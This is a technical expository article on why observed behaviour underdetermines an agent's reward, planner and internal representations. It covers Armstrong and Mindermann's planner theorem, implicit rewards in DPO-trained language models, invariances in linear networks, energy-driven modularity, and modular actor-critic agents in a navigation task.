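In this setting, a reward function *R* assigns each combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A *planner* is a function *p* that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, habits and mistakes. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function it is given, and an impatient or forgetful one returns a worse policy. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

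The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

The coin game shows what this allows. Reduce it to two states, with either a coin or a hole directly ahead, and two actions, stepping forward and turning. The policy is to step forward at a coin and turn at a hole. The obvious explanation is a sensible planner with a reward of 1 for coins and −1 for falling into holes. Armstrong and Mindermann give three *degenerate* pairs that fit equally well:

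- an indifferent planner, which ignores its input and returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward $R_\pi$ of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward $-R_\pi$.

| State | Action | Zero reward | $R_\pi$ | $-R_\pi$ |
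|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin ahead | forward | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Coin ahead | turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hole ahead | forward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hole ahead | turn | 0 | 1 | −1 |

At the coin, the greedy planner compares a reward of 1 for stepping forward with 0 for turning, so it steps forward. At the hole, the rewards are reversed and it turns. The anti-greedy planner chooses the action with the lower reward. At the coin, it steps forward because that gives −1 and turning gives 0. At the hole, it turns because turning gives −1 and stepping forward gives 0. The indifferent planner makes the same moves without using its rewards, which are all zero. The behaviour is therefore consistent with a character that has no goals, one that achieves its goals perfectly, or one that fails at them on every step.

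More observation would not help, because this theorem assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works. Some other ambiguities about reward disappear with more data, for example when an agent has never faced a choice between two things it might want.

Counting the planners shows why. If each reward can only be −1, 0 or 1, the four rows of the table allow 81 reward functions, and there are four possible policies. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4⁸¹ possible planners. For any given reward function, a quarter of them return the observed policy. An observer who starts by treating all planners as equally likely therefore learns nothing about the reward from the policy. The observer has to favour some planners before seeing the policy to learn anything about the reward from it.

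The mistake could be harmful if a machine acts on the reward it infers. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about *regret*, the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. If any reward function might be the true one, then whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

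### Why the simplest description does not settle it

The degenerate pairs seem contrived, and one might hope that a preference for simple explanations would eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, *K*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object.

Any compatible pair already contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces it. If the instruction to do so takes *a* bits, then

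$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + a$$

In the other direction, the indifferent pair needs only the policy and a short wrapper of *b* bits. Combining the two gives

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + b \le K(p, R) + a + b$$

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest. Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits, *a* is 20 and *b* is 30. Then every compatible pair takes at least 980 bits, and the indifferent pair takes at most 1,030. Similar reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

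This shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that the intended pair is more complex. For a chess program that searches for checkmate, the shortest description of the policy may well consist of the search and the goal, in which case the intended pair would also be near the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for people, the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something. A reasonable account of human planning would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when challenged. A reasonable pair therefore includes many judgements that the policy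 does not contain. These arguments are plausible but qualitative, and the conjecture remains unproved.

Reversing the signs causes trouble even for the chess program. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that does with *R* what *p* does with −*R*. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A program that seeks checkmate competently is barely simpler than one that has the opposite goal and always picks the worst move for it, because the second program is longer by only two minus signs.

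All of this depends on the programming language. Someone could make the intended pair the simplest by designing a language in which the symbol 0 stands for that pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Designing such a language requires already knowing the intended pair. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to languages they call *c-reasonable*, in which turning any pair into a degenerate one, or reversing both its signs, adds at most *c* bits. Ordinary programming languages probably qualify for a fairly small *c*, since the greedy planner is little more than a loop that finds the largest number.

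But even a small *c* can matter, because the standard simplicity prior halves a description's probability for each extra bit. A gap of 50 bits is a factor of about 10¹⁵. Two pairs of "comparable" complexity can have very different probabilities, and which is more probable may depend on minor features of the language, which is a poor basis for deciding what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation cannot supply. People often agree about each other's preferences, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

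### What a fixed planner reveals

The usual assumption in machine learning is that the agent is *soft-optimal*, meaning that it favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one. Let *Q*(*a*) be the *action value*, the total reward expected after taking action *a* in the current state. The agent picks its probabilities π(*a*) to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big[\,Q(a) - \beta \log \pi(a)\,\big]$$

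The second term is a bonus for keeping options open, and the *temperature* β, a positive number, sets its size. To find the best probabilities, define

$$V = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q(a)/\beta} \qquad\qquad \pi^*(a) = e^{(Q(a) - V)/\beta}$$

The definition of *V* ensures that the probabilities π\*(*a*) add up to 1. Replacing *Q*(*a*) with *V* + β log π\*(*a*) turns the agent's objective into

$$V - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}$$

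The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets are identical. The agent therefore does best by choosing π\*, and *V* is the value of the state. Taking logarithms gives the soft-optimal identity:

$$\log \pi^*(a) = \frac{Q(a) - V}{\beta}$$

Suppose stepping forward has an action value of 2, turning has 0, and β is 1. Then *V* is about 2.13, and the character steps forward with probability 0.88. An observer who knows β can recover the difference of 2 between the action values from the probabilities, but not the values themselves, because 7 and 5 would give the same probabilities. If β is unknown, the observer can't recover the difference either, because action values of 4 and 0 at a temperature of 2 would also fit. So would the sign-reversed pair, −2 and 0 at a temperature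 of −1, which is excluded only by assuming that β is positive.

The identity extends to behaviour over several steps. If an action leads to a known next state, its action value is the immediate reward plus the value of that state, so

$$\beta \log \pi^*(a) = r + V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the temporal-difference error, so in this model an action's log-probability reflects how the step changes the agent's prospects. The equation also implies that the observer cannot fully identify the reward. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number and is zero in states that end the game. Adding $\Phi_{\text{next}} - \Phi_{\text{now}}$ to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For example, a designer might add one point for each step towards an exit and subtract one point for each step away. Every route between the same two squares earns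 the same total bonus, so the best route stays the best.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applied this to language models. Each token is an action, and the next state is the text with that token added. The paper showed that every language model is soft-optimal for some reward. One reward that always works is β log π, which makes *V* zero everywhere. This is the soft version of the greedy pair, since it rewards the model for whatever it was already likely to do. A network with random weights also has such a reward, so the result is not evidence that training created a reward component.

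A recovered reward is more informative when there are other reasons to think the behaviour came from good choices. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, Li and colleagues derived a reward from the outputs of ordinary language models in 2025. Their proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) treats models fine-tuned on expert answers in a similar way, splitting each token's log-probability into a task reward and a change in value. The assumption is more convincing for selected expert answers than for web text, because many writers of web text were not demonstrating expertise.

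### Reading a reward out of a language model

The ordinary way to train a language model on human preferences uses a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without one. They began with the usual training objective, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from a *reference model*, normally the language model before preference training. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the best policy is

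$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This follows from the same argument as before, with the reference model's probabilities as the starting point. *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

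Human comparisons depend only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and *Z*(*x*) is the same for both, so it cancels. The training program can therefore put the log-ratios directly into the preference formula and adjust the language model, which serves as its own reward model, until it predicts people's choices.

Suppose β is 1 and training raises the probability of answer A from 0.001 to 0.002 while lowering that of answer B from 0.050 to 0.025. Training has multiplied A's probability by 2 and B's by 0.5, so their implicit rewards differ by log 4, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 80%. The implicit reward therefore ranks A above B, even though the model still produces B more than twelve times as often as A.

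Direct preference optimisation worked well on models with up to 6 billion weights. When the models summarised Reddit posts, OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, rated their summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for conventional reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. For this kind of training, engineers can merge the reward model into the policy without an obvious loss of performance.

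It doesn't follow that reward and action are one thing. The implicit reward is a comparison between two models, so the trained model does not contain it on its own. If the reference model had given A a probability of 0.004, A's implicit reward would be negative, even though the trained model and its behaviour would be the same. The reward is also determined only up to an amount that depends on the prompt alone, so it can rank two answers to the same question but cannot show whether the model does better by its own standard on one question than on another.

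Where a system reads its reward also affects what it learns. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit reward models with explicit ones, which attach a small output head to the language model's final representation. Both kinds used the same initial language models, data and training objective. In tests on six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the implicit ones did worse when the test answers were paraphrases or translations, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues trace the difference to the implicit models' greater reliance on the particular tokens in an answer. Raising the implicit reward of one answer may not change the reward of another that means the same but uses different words, or may even lower it.

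Another of their experiments shows that a model can reward correct answers reliably without being able to produce them. They trained a model with about a billion weights to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit reward's 98.0%. But when the same model had to produce routes, none were correct, even for networks it had trained on.

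The formula explains how this can happen. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion and barely changes the probabilities of wrong routes, the correct route ends up with a clearly higher implicit reward. The same weights can therefore evaluate routes well while the model still almost never writes the correct one. The experiment separates the two abilities, but without ablations it does not show that different parts of the network handle them.

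### The same behaviour with different insides

Behaviour leaves the inner workings open too, even when both the planner and the reward are known. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. The first layer $W_1$ turns the input *x* into a hidden representation, and the second layer $W_2$ turns that into the output:

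$$h = W_1 x \qquad\qquad y = W_2 h$$

Take any matrix *Q* that has an inverse (unrelated to the action value above), multiply the first layer by *Q*, and undo the change in the second layer:

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x$$

The hidden representation is now *Qh*, but the output is the same for every input.

For example, the network might have two hidden neurons, the first holding a value estimate and the second a score for moving left. On some screen they hold 3 and 1, and the second layer passes these values on unchanged. If *Q* rotates the representation by 45 degrees, the neurons instead hold (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41 and (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83, and the new second layer converts them back to 3 and 1.

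Ablation gives different results in the two networks. Setting the first neuron to zero in the original network removes the value estimate and leaves the score for moving left at 1. In the rotated network, the same change turns the outputs from 3 and 1 into 2 and 2, so both are wrong. A researcher who ablates single neurons would find two functional units in the original network and none in the rotated one, although the intact networks behave identically.

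The rotated network still handles the two jobs in separate subspaces, the sum and the difference of the activities, so the rotation only hides the functional modularity. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such subspaces.

Other choices of *Q* stretch the representation as well as rotating it. Researchers often compare networks by checking which inputs produce similar hidden patterns. Rotation preserves these similarities, but stretching can change them almost arbitrarily. Braun and colleagues chose weights for a network that solved a task of learning where items belong in a hierarchy, while the items' hidden representations, plotted together, formed the outline of an elephant.

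Training doesn't usually produce arbitrary hidden representations, and the effect of random noise in the weights may explain why. Large hidden activities amplify errors in the second layer's weights, and large second-layer weights amplify errors from the first layer, so the networks that best tolerate this noise keep both small. Braun and colleagues proved that requiring this tolerance fixes the similarities between hidden representations, leaving only rotations and reflections free. Requiring small weights, which many training methods favour, has the same effect. Neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noise in the input fixes the similarities, so two networks can generalise equally well and still have differently organised hidden representations.

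Most practical networks include a nonlinear step, commonly the *ReLU*, which replaces a neuron's negative values with zero. Because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, rotating the neurons' activities generally changes the output. Some changes still leave the output exactly the same, such as reordering neurons, duplicating them, or adding ones that the next layer ignores. Many more changes are possible if the network only has to give the same answers on its training data. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it so that the neurons' activities on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network still assigned the same class to every training image.

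### What access to the inside can add

These results limit what anyone can conclude from behaviour alone, but a researcher with a trained network can also examine and change the network itself. Suppose two programs play the reduced coin game correctly. One is a lookup table. The other stores 1 for coins and −1 for holes, and calculates which action leads to the higher number. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they are equally good candidates for the indifferent pair. But swapping the second program's stored numbers makes the character avoid coins and walk into holes. The lookup table has no numbers that could be changed in a single step to produce this behaviour. An intervention can therefore provide evidence for one division over another even when the unmodified programs behave identically.

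The sign-reversed pair survives this test. Someone could describe the stored numbers as costs rather than rewards, and the program as one that seeks the highest cost. Every intervention would have the same result under both descriptions, because they only label the same mechanism differently. The usual rule that agents pursue what they value settles which label to use, but it is a convention about words. Looking inside the program can therefore rule out an indifferent planner but not a consistent change of sign.

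Behaviour also becomes more informative when an agent works under many different rewards. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) proved that if an agent learns action values by training on a rich enough set of rewards, those values determine a unique and accurate model of the world, even if the agent never builds an explicit one.

For example, suppose an action leads to one of three rooms with unknown probabilities, and the agent receives no reward before it arrives. If the rooms are worth 1, 0 and 0 under one reward, an action value of 0.5 implies that the first room has a probability of 0.5, but the split between the other two is still unknown. If the rooms are worth 0, 1 and 0 under another reward, an action value of 0.3 implies that the second room has a probability of 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for the third.

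This result does not contradict the planner theorem, in which the observer sees one policy and knows neither the reward nor the planner. Here the observer knows the rewards, which vary, but not how the world responds. The result suggests that agents that accept goals as input are better subjects for this kind of analysis, since an observer can change the goal and watch what stays the same. But it shows only that the action values contain enough information to reconstruct a world model, not that any part of the agent holds one.

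### When the best representation separates its sources

If behaviour leaves the inner arrangement open, something else must explain why some networks have neurons that respond to one thing and others don't. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derived an exact answer for a simple class of networks. They considered *linear autoencoders*, which encode a set of quantities, called *sources*, as neural activities and then reconstruct the sources from those activities. With sources *s* and activities *z*, the network must satisfy

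$$z = W_{\text{in}}s + b_{\text{in}} \qquad s = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}} \qquad z \ge 0$$

Activities cannot be negative because real neurons cannot fire at negative rates. The solution is the network that uses the least energy, measured by the squared activities and squared weights, among all networks that reconstruct the sources perfectly. The representation is modular if each neuron depends on at most one source.

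Two uncorrelated sources, each ranging from −1 to 1 with an average of zero, can be represented by a single neuron that adds them, $z = s_1 + s_2 + b$, or by two neurons, one for each source. The two options use the same energy except for the constants, or biases, that keep the activities from going negative. Each of the two separate neurons needs a bias of 1, so their biases add 1² + 1² = 2 to the energy. The single neuron needs a bias large enough to offset the lowest value the sum reaches.

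Whether the mixed neuron has a lower penalty than separate neurons depends on whether the two sources reach their extremes together. If the data include a case where both sources are at −1, the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, which adds a penalty of 4, and separate neurons have the lower total. If the sum never falls below −1, a bias of 1 is enough, the penalty is only 1, and the mixed neuron has the lower total. The rest of the network must still be able to recover both sources, for example from other neurons with different mixtures.

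The general condition covers correlated sources and any number of them. First subtract each source's average and, if necessary, flip its sign so that its minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum. The best representation is modular if every set of weights *w* that mixes sources satisfies

$$\Big(\min_i w^\top s^{(i)}\Big)^2 + \sum_{j \ne k} w_j w_k \langle s_j s_k \rangle \;>\; \sum_j \Big(w_j \min_i s_j^{(i)}\Big)^2$$

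Here *i* runs over the data, and the angle brackets stand for an average. The first term is the squared bias of a mixed neuron, the second corrects for correlations, and the right-hand side is the total for separate neurons. If even one mixture violates the inequality, the best representation contains mixed neurons.

Three small datasets show how this works. In each, both sources range from −1 to 1.

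| Data points | Correlation | Best representation |
|---|---|---|
| The four corners (±1, ±1), equally often | 0 | modular |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), equally often | 0 | mixed |
| The four corners, with matching signs 80% of the time | 0.6 | modular |

The sources in the last row separate despite being strongly correlated, because every combination of their extreme values occurs. Those in the middle row are uncorrelated but mix, because those combinations are missing. This corrects an earlier theory, which could guarantee separation only for statistically independent sources.

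Dorrell and colleagues proved the condition only for linear networks, but they tested its main prediction in nonlinear ones. One network was given images with a single bright pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. It developed separate neurons for the two answers only when its energy use was limited and its activities could not be negative. Removing combinations of region and position at the corners of the range made individual neurons encode both answers, whereas removing combinations along the diagonal did not.

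In another experiment, a linear recurrent network had to track its position in a room and its displacement from a reward. The reward appeared at random locations in some rooms and always in one of two places in others. As the researchers increased the share of rooms with fixed locations, position and reward became more correlated, but the network kept separate neurons for each. Individual neurons encoded both only when every room used the fixed locations, because some combinations of position and displacement then never occurred. The researchers suggest that this explains why two animal studies disagreed about whether the brain's position-coding cells also respond to reward.

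The theory requires perfect reconstruction, so a single rare data point can decide the outcome. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, very rare points no longer affected the outcome. The theory also takes the sources as given, so it cannot show that perception, value and action are the right quantities. A mixed result means that individual neurons respond to more than one source, but the neurons together may still represent the sources in separate directions.

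Still, the result gives a testable prediction about systems such as the coin game, whose encoder is nonlinear and does not have to reconstruct anything. If levels with few coins always have many holes, energy efficiency favours an encoder that mixes the two quantities. Adding levels with few of both and levels with many of both should favour separating them, even though the wiring and the reward stay the same.

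## Agents built with separate parts for state, value and action

Energy limits may lead a network to use separate neurons, but designers can also separate its parts directly, by denying one part something it would need to do a particular job. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki used this method to separate the part that estimates an agent's state from the part that estimates the value of its actions (*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, 2024). Garcin, McInroe and colleagues gave actors and critics separate encoders and measured what information ended up in each (*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

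### A steering task borrowed from macaques

In earlier experiments, macaques used a joystick to steer through a virtual world. A target appeared on the ground between 1 and 4 metres away, within 35 degrees of straight ahead, and vanished after 0.3 seconds. The monkey got a drop of juice if it stopped within 65 centimetres of where the target had been. Small triangles covered the ground and showed how fast the monkey was moving, but each lasted only about a quarter of a second, so they could not serve as landmarks.

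The monkey therefore has to keep track of its own position. Zhang and colleagues call such a running estimate of the state a *belief*. Their artificial agents receive noisy readings of their forward and turning speeds, the target's position for the first 0.3 seconds, and their own last action. The actor uses this information to choose the next joystick command. During training, a critic estimates the action value of that command.

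A good belief combines two sources of evidence about speed. The last command predicts a speed, and the triangles provide an observation of it. If the errors in the two sources have standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_o$, the best estimate is

$$\hat v = v_{\text{pred}} + K\,(v_{\text{obs}} - v_{\text{pred}}) \qquad\qquad K = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_o^2}$$

This is the speed calculation in a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for combining noisy evidence. During training, $\sigma_a$ was 40 cm/s and $\sigma_o$ was 20 cm/s, so *K* is 1,600/2,000, or 0.8. If the speed predicted from the command is 100 cm/s and the speed estimated from the triangles is 120 cm/s, the best estimate is 116 cm/s. Adding up the estimated movements over time gives the position.

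### How the wiring confines each computation

All the agents have separate actor and critic networks, and the experiment varies how each network is divided internally. A *holistic* actor or critic has a single recurrent module of 220 units, which has memory because its activity at one step feeds into the next. A *modular* one has a recurrent module of 128 units followed by two layers of 300 neurons without memory.

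```
Holistic critic
observation, last action, current action --> memory module --> value

Modular critic
observation, last action --> memory module --> memoryless module --> value

^

|

current action
```

The modular critic's wiring limits what each module can compute. Forming a belief requires evidence collected over time, and only the first module has memory, so the second cannot work out the belief for itself. The first module cannot accurately compute the current action's value because only the second receives that action as input. For example, when the agent is beside a hole in the coin game, predicting the reward for a move requires knowing whether the move is towards the hole.

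Zhang's *Tutorial 3*, a teaching version of the experiment, gives the code for both actors. With those layer sizes, the holistic actor has about 201,000 parameters and the modular actor about 199,000, so size cannot explain much of any difference in their performance.

Zhang and colleagues admit that they could not confine the actor's computation of the action to one module, as they had confined the critic's computation of action value. The critic takes the current action as an input, so they could withhold it from part of the critic, but the actor outputs the action and has no equivalent input to withhold. The actor's second module might compute the whole action from the belief, or the first might do most of the computation and the second only pass on the result. The modular agent therefore has a confined state estimate and a confined action value, but its wiring does not reserve any part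 for choosing actions.

The critic's first module cannot compute the value of a particular action, but it could still estimate how promising the situation is, given how the actor usually behaves. For example, if the agent is heading straight for a nearby target, the belief alone is enough to predict that it will probably earn a reward soon. The wiring also doesn't determine where information ends up. The first module sends its belief to the second, so a probe might find the belief in both. The researchers say explicitly that the labels on their diagram show what each module can compute, not what it encodes.

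Even in the fully modular agent, the actor and the critic each have their own memory module and learn their own belief. The usual diagram instead shows a single perception box that feeds every later component.

### What the four kinds of agent learned

Zhang and colleagues trained all four combinations of holistic and modular actors and critics, with eight random seeds each. Every kind of agent learned the task, but those with modular critics approached perfect accuracy in fewer trials and varied less between seeds. They also followed shorter, straighter paths and earned more rewards per second. The fully modular agent tended to stop near the edge of the reward zone, which saves time, while the holistic agent went closer to the centre.

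The critic's design mattered more than the actor's. Only the actor operates after training, but it has learned from the critic's estimates. Modular critics' temporal-difference errors fell faster and ended lower, so these critics gave their actors a better training signal. The researchers also built an agent with a holistic critic and an actor that received its belief from a hand-written Kalman filter adapted for curved movement. This agent took less efficient paths and earned fewer rewards per second than the modular agent. Its good state estimate did not make up for its poor critic, which suggests that state estimation and the critic contribute separately to behaviour.

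The researchers added noise after training to find out which evidence each agent relied on. An agent with *K* near 0.8 should lose more performance from noisier observations than from noisier predictions. The fully modular agent showed this pattern. Agents with holistic critics lost more from noisier predictions, so they had come to rely on the less reliable source. They needed much longer training, or training data with a larger contrast between the two noise levels, to correct this.

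Zhang and colleagues used linear probes on the networks' modules and found accurate information about the task variables in both actors and critics. They also predicted the agent's position from the actor's memory module. Under the training conditions, the predictions were close to the true positions for every kind of agent, including the holistic one. A network can therefore carry a readable state estimate without being built with a separate memory module.

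### Faster joysticks and unexpected pushes

The differences grew when the researchers froze the weights and changed the task. They first made the joystick 1.5 or 2 times as sensitive, so repeating the familiar commands would have carried an agent past the target. The fully modular agent made the smallest errors, comparable to those of monkeys in the same test.

The speed formula suggests why. Suppose a command used to produce 100 cm/s and now produces 200. An agent with *K* = 0.8 estimates its speed as 100 + 0.8 × 100 = 180 cm/s. With *K* = 0.2 the estimate is 120, so the agent greatly underestimates the distance it has travelled and overshoots.

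In the second test, an outside force pushed the agents off course for one second, moving them forwards or backwards at up to 200 cm/s and turning them left or right at up to 120 degrees per second. Agents with modular critics again made errors comparable to the monkeys' and much smaller than those of agents with holistic critics. In both tests, the kinds of agent whose positions were harder to decode also steered less accurately, and decoding and steering errors were correlated across trials. This makes it more plausible that the actor uses the position a probe decodes, though only an intervention could establish that.

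Both changes happen to favour agents that rely on observation, because each makes the old predictions wrong. To check how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained 16 modular and 16 holistic agents under different combinations of observation and prediction noise. The modular agents trained with noisy observations and reliable predictions learned to rely on prediction and transferred worst of the modular agents. When the researchers tested the original agents with observations much noisier than predictions, the holistic agent beat the modular one. They conclude that the modular design helped because it suited these tasks, and they do not expect it to help in every task.

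### Same modules, different connections

The modular critic might have done better just because it had two modules. Zhang and colleagues therefore built three more critics of similar size, varying the type of the second module and which modules had access to the current action.

| Critic | Modules | Access to the current action | What the wiring confines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (holistic) | one with memory | the only module | nothing |
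| 2 | two with memory | both | nothing |
| 3 | one with memory, one without | both | belief |
| 4 | two with memory | second only | value |
| 5 (modular) | one with memory, one without | second only | belief and value |

They combined these critics with three kinds of actor and trained the agents for 100,000 trials, ten times as long as before. Critics 3 and 5 have the same modules and differ only in their access to the action, but critic 5 did better on harder versions of the joystick and push tests. Critic 3 did no better there than critic 1, which has a single module. Critic 4 likewise did better than critic 2. Confining the belief helped only when the value was confined too, since critic 5 beat critic 4 but critic 3 did not beat critic 2.

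These comparisons rule out the number of modules as the explanation. They are less decisive about specialisation, because restricting the action to the second module also changes how the actor learns. In this training method, the actor learns from how the critic's estimate changes with the action. In critic 5, that signal travels from the value back to the action through the memoryless layers alone. In critic 3, it also passes through the memory module, which may make it less useful. The actor could therefore learn better from critic 5 even if the critic's modules were no more specialised. Ablating the trained modules might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

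### Two reasons to separate the actor from the critic

Agents that learn from images usually share one encoder between the actor and the critic, as the agent in the coin game does. Sharing saves computation, and errors in the value estimate help train the encoder. Researchers have proposed two reasons why it can do harm.

One reason to separate the actor from the critic is *gradient interference*. The gradient of an objective gives the direction in which each weight should move to improve it. If the value estimate would improve by raising a shared weight by 0.3, and the policy would improve by lowering it by 0.2, the combined update raises the weight by 0.1 and makes the policy slightly worse. Cobbe and colleagues designed phasic policy gradient in 2020 to reduce this conflict. Separation also lets the critic train on each batch of experience more times than the actor, which overfits sooner.

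Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different reason, which is that the value estimate needs information the policy would do better without. They compared two levels of a game called Ninja. The opening screens are equivalent apart from colours and background patterns, and in both the right move is to go right. But a standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and the reward of 10 comes only at the end. If each step of delay reduces the reward by 1%, the opening screens are worth

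$$10 \times 0.99^{24} \approx 7.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 6.1$$

An encoder that helps predict these values has to distinguish the levels, perhaps by learning that a black background means a short level and a blue one means a long level. A policy that shares the encoder may also start to depend on the background, and fail in a new level where the colours mean something else.

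Using two networks was not enough to solve the problem in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments. According to Raileanu and Fergus, the separate networks trained far worse than a shared one and made no visible progress on many games, because the policy's own training signal was too sparse and noisy to build a good encoder. Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained the policy network to also predict the *advantage*, how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. The advantage of going right can be the same on both opening screens even though their values differ.

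They also trained the policy's encoder against a second network that predicted which of two screens from the same game came first. To make those predictions fail, the encoder had to discard clues about how much of the level remained. The resulting agent achieved the best results up to then on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. This is some evidence that choosing good moves does not require knowing how much of the level remains. However, the encoder was restricted throughout training, so it might have learned to play differently from an unrestricted network.

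The separation in this design is incomplete because the policy network learns to predict advantages computed from the critic's estimates. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) still uses the version with separate networks and an advantage prediction, for the reason Raileanu and Fergus gave.

### Four measures of information

Garcin and colleagues make a stronger claim than either explanation. They argue that the best representation for an actor and the best one for a critic generally differ, so a shared encoder usually cannot be best for both. They test this with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

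$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If *X* and *Y* are independent, *p*(*x*, *y*) equals *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero. If *X* always reveals the result of a fair coin toss *Y*, the mutual information is log 2, or one bit.

Let *Z* be the representation of the current screen and *Z′* that of the next. The four measures are:

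- *I*(*Z*; *L*), how well the representation identifies which training level the agent is in;
- *I*(*Z*; *V*), how well it predicts value, measured from the rewards that the agent went on to collect;
- *I*((*Z*, *Z′*); *A*), how well two consecutive representations reveal the action taken between them;
- *I*(*Z*; *Z′*), how well one representation predicts the next, or how easily one could tell a consecutive pair from a pair drawn at random.

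Information about the level matters because it limits how much an agent can overfit. If every value lies between −*D*/2 and *D*/2 and there are *n* training levels, the average reward on the training levels exceeds the average over all levels by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{n}\, I(Z_A;L)}$$

where $Z_A$ is the actor's representation. With values between −10 and 10 and 200 training levels, the bound is $2\sqrt{I}$. An actor with one unit of information about the level (measured in natural logarithms) can lose at most 2 points on average when it moves to the full range of levels, and one with a quarter of a unit can lose at most 1. An actor with more information could still generalise perfectly, since the formula sets a ceiling and does not predict the actual loss.

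### The assembly line

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part it must judge next. It accepts or rejects each part and earns more for a correct judgement than for a mistake. Accepting a defective part ends the episode early.

If a correct judgement earns 1 point and there is no discounting, an agent that always judges correctly will earn one point for every part left. The value of a situation is therefore the number of parts left, while the right action depends only on whether the current part is defective.

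| Situation | Actor needs | Critic needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 parts left, current one good | accept | 3 |
| 3 parts left, current one defective | reject | 3 |
| 1 part left, current one good | accept | 1 |
| 1 part left, current one defective | reject | 1 |

If these four situations are equally common, the smallest representation that works for the actor has two states and carries one bit about the right action and none about value. The critic's smallest representation carries one bit about value and none about the right action. An actor that received only the critic's representation could not tell good parts from defective ones. Its safest policy would be to reject everything, because rejecting a part never ends the episode.

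In the example, knowing whether one part is defective does not help predict whether the next one is, so *I*(*Z*; *Z′*) is zero for the actor. It is high for the critic, which tracks the number of parts left, because that number falls by one each time. The actor's representation reveals which action a competent agent took, whereas the critic's count is the same after a correct acceptance and a correct rejection. The critic's representation also carries more information about the level, since only levels with many parts reach high values.

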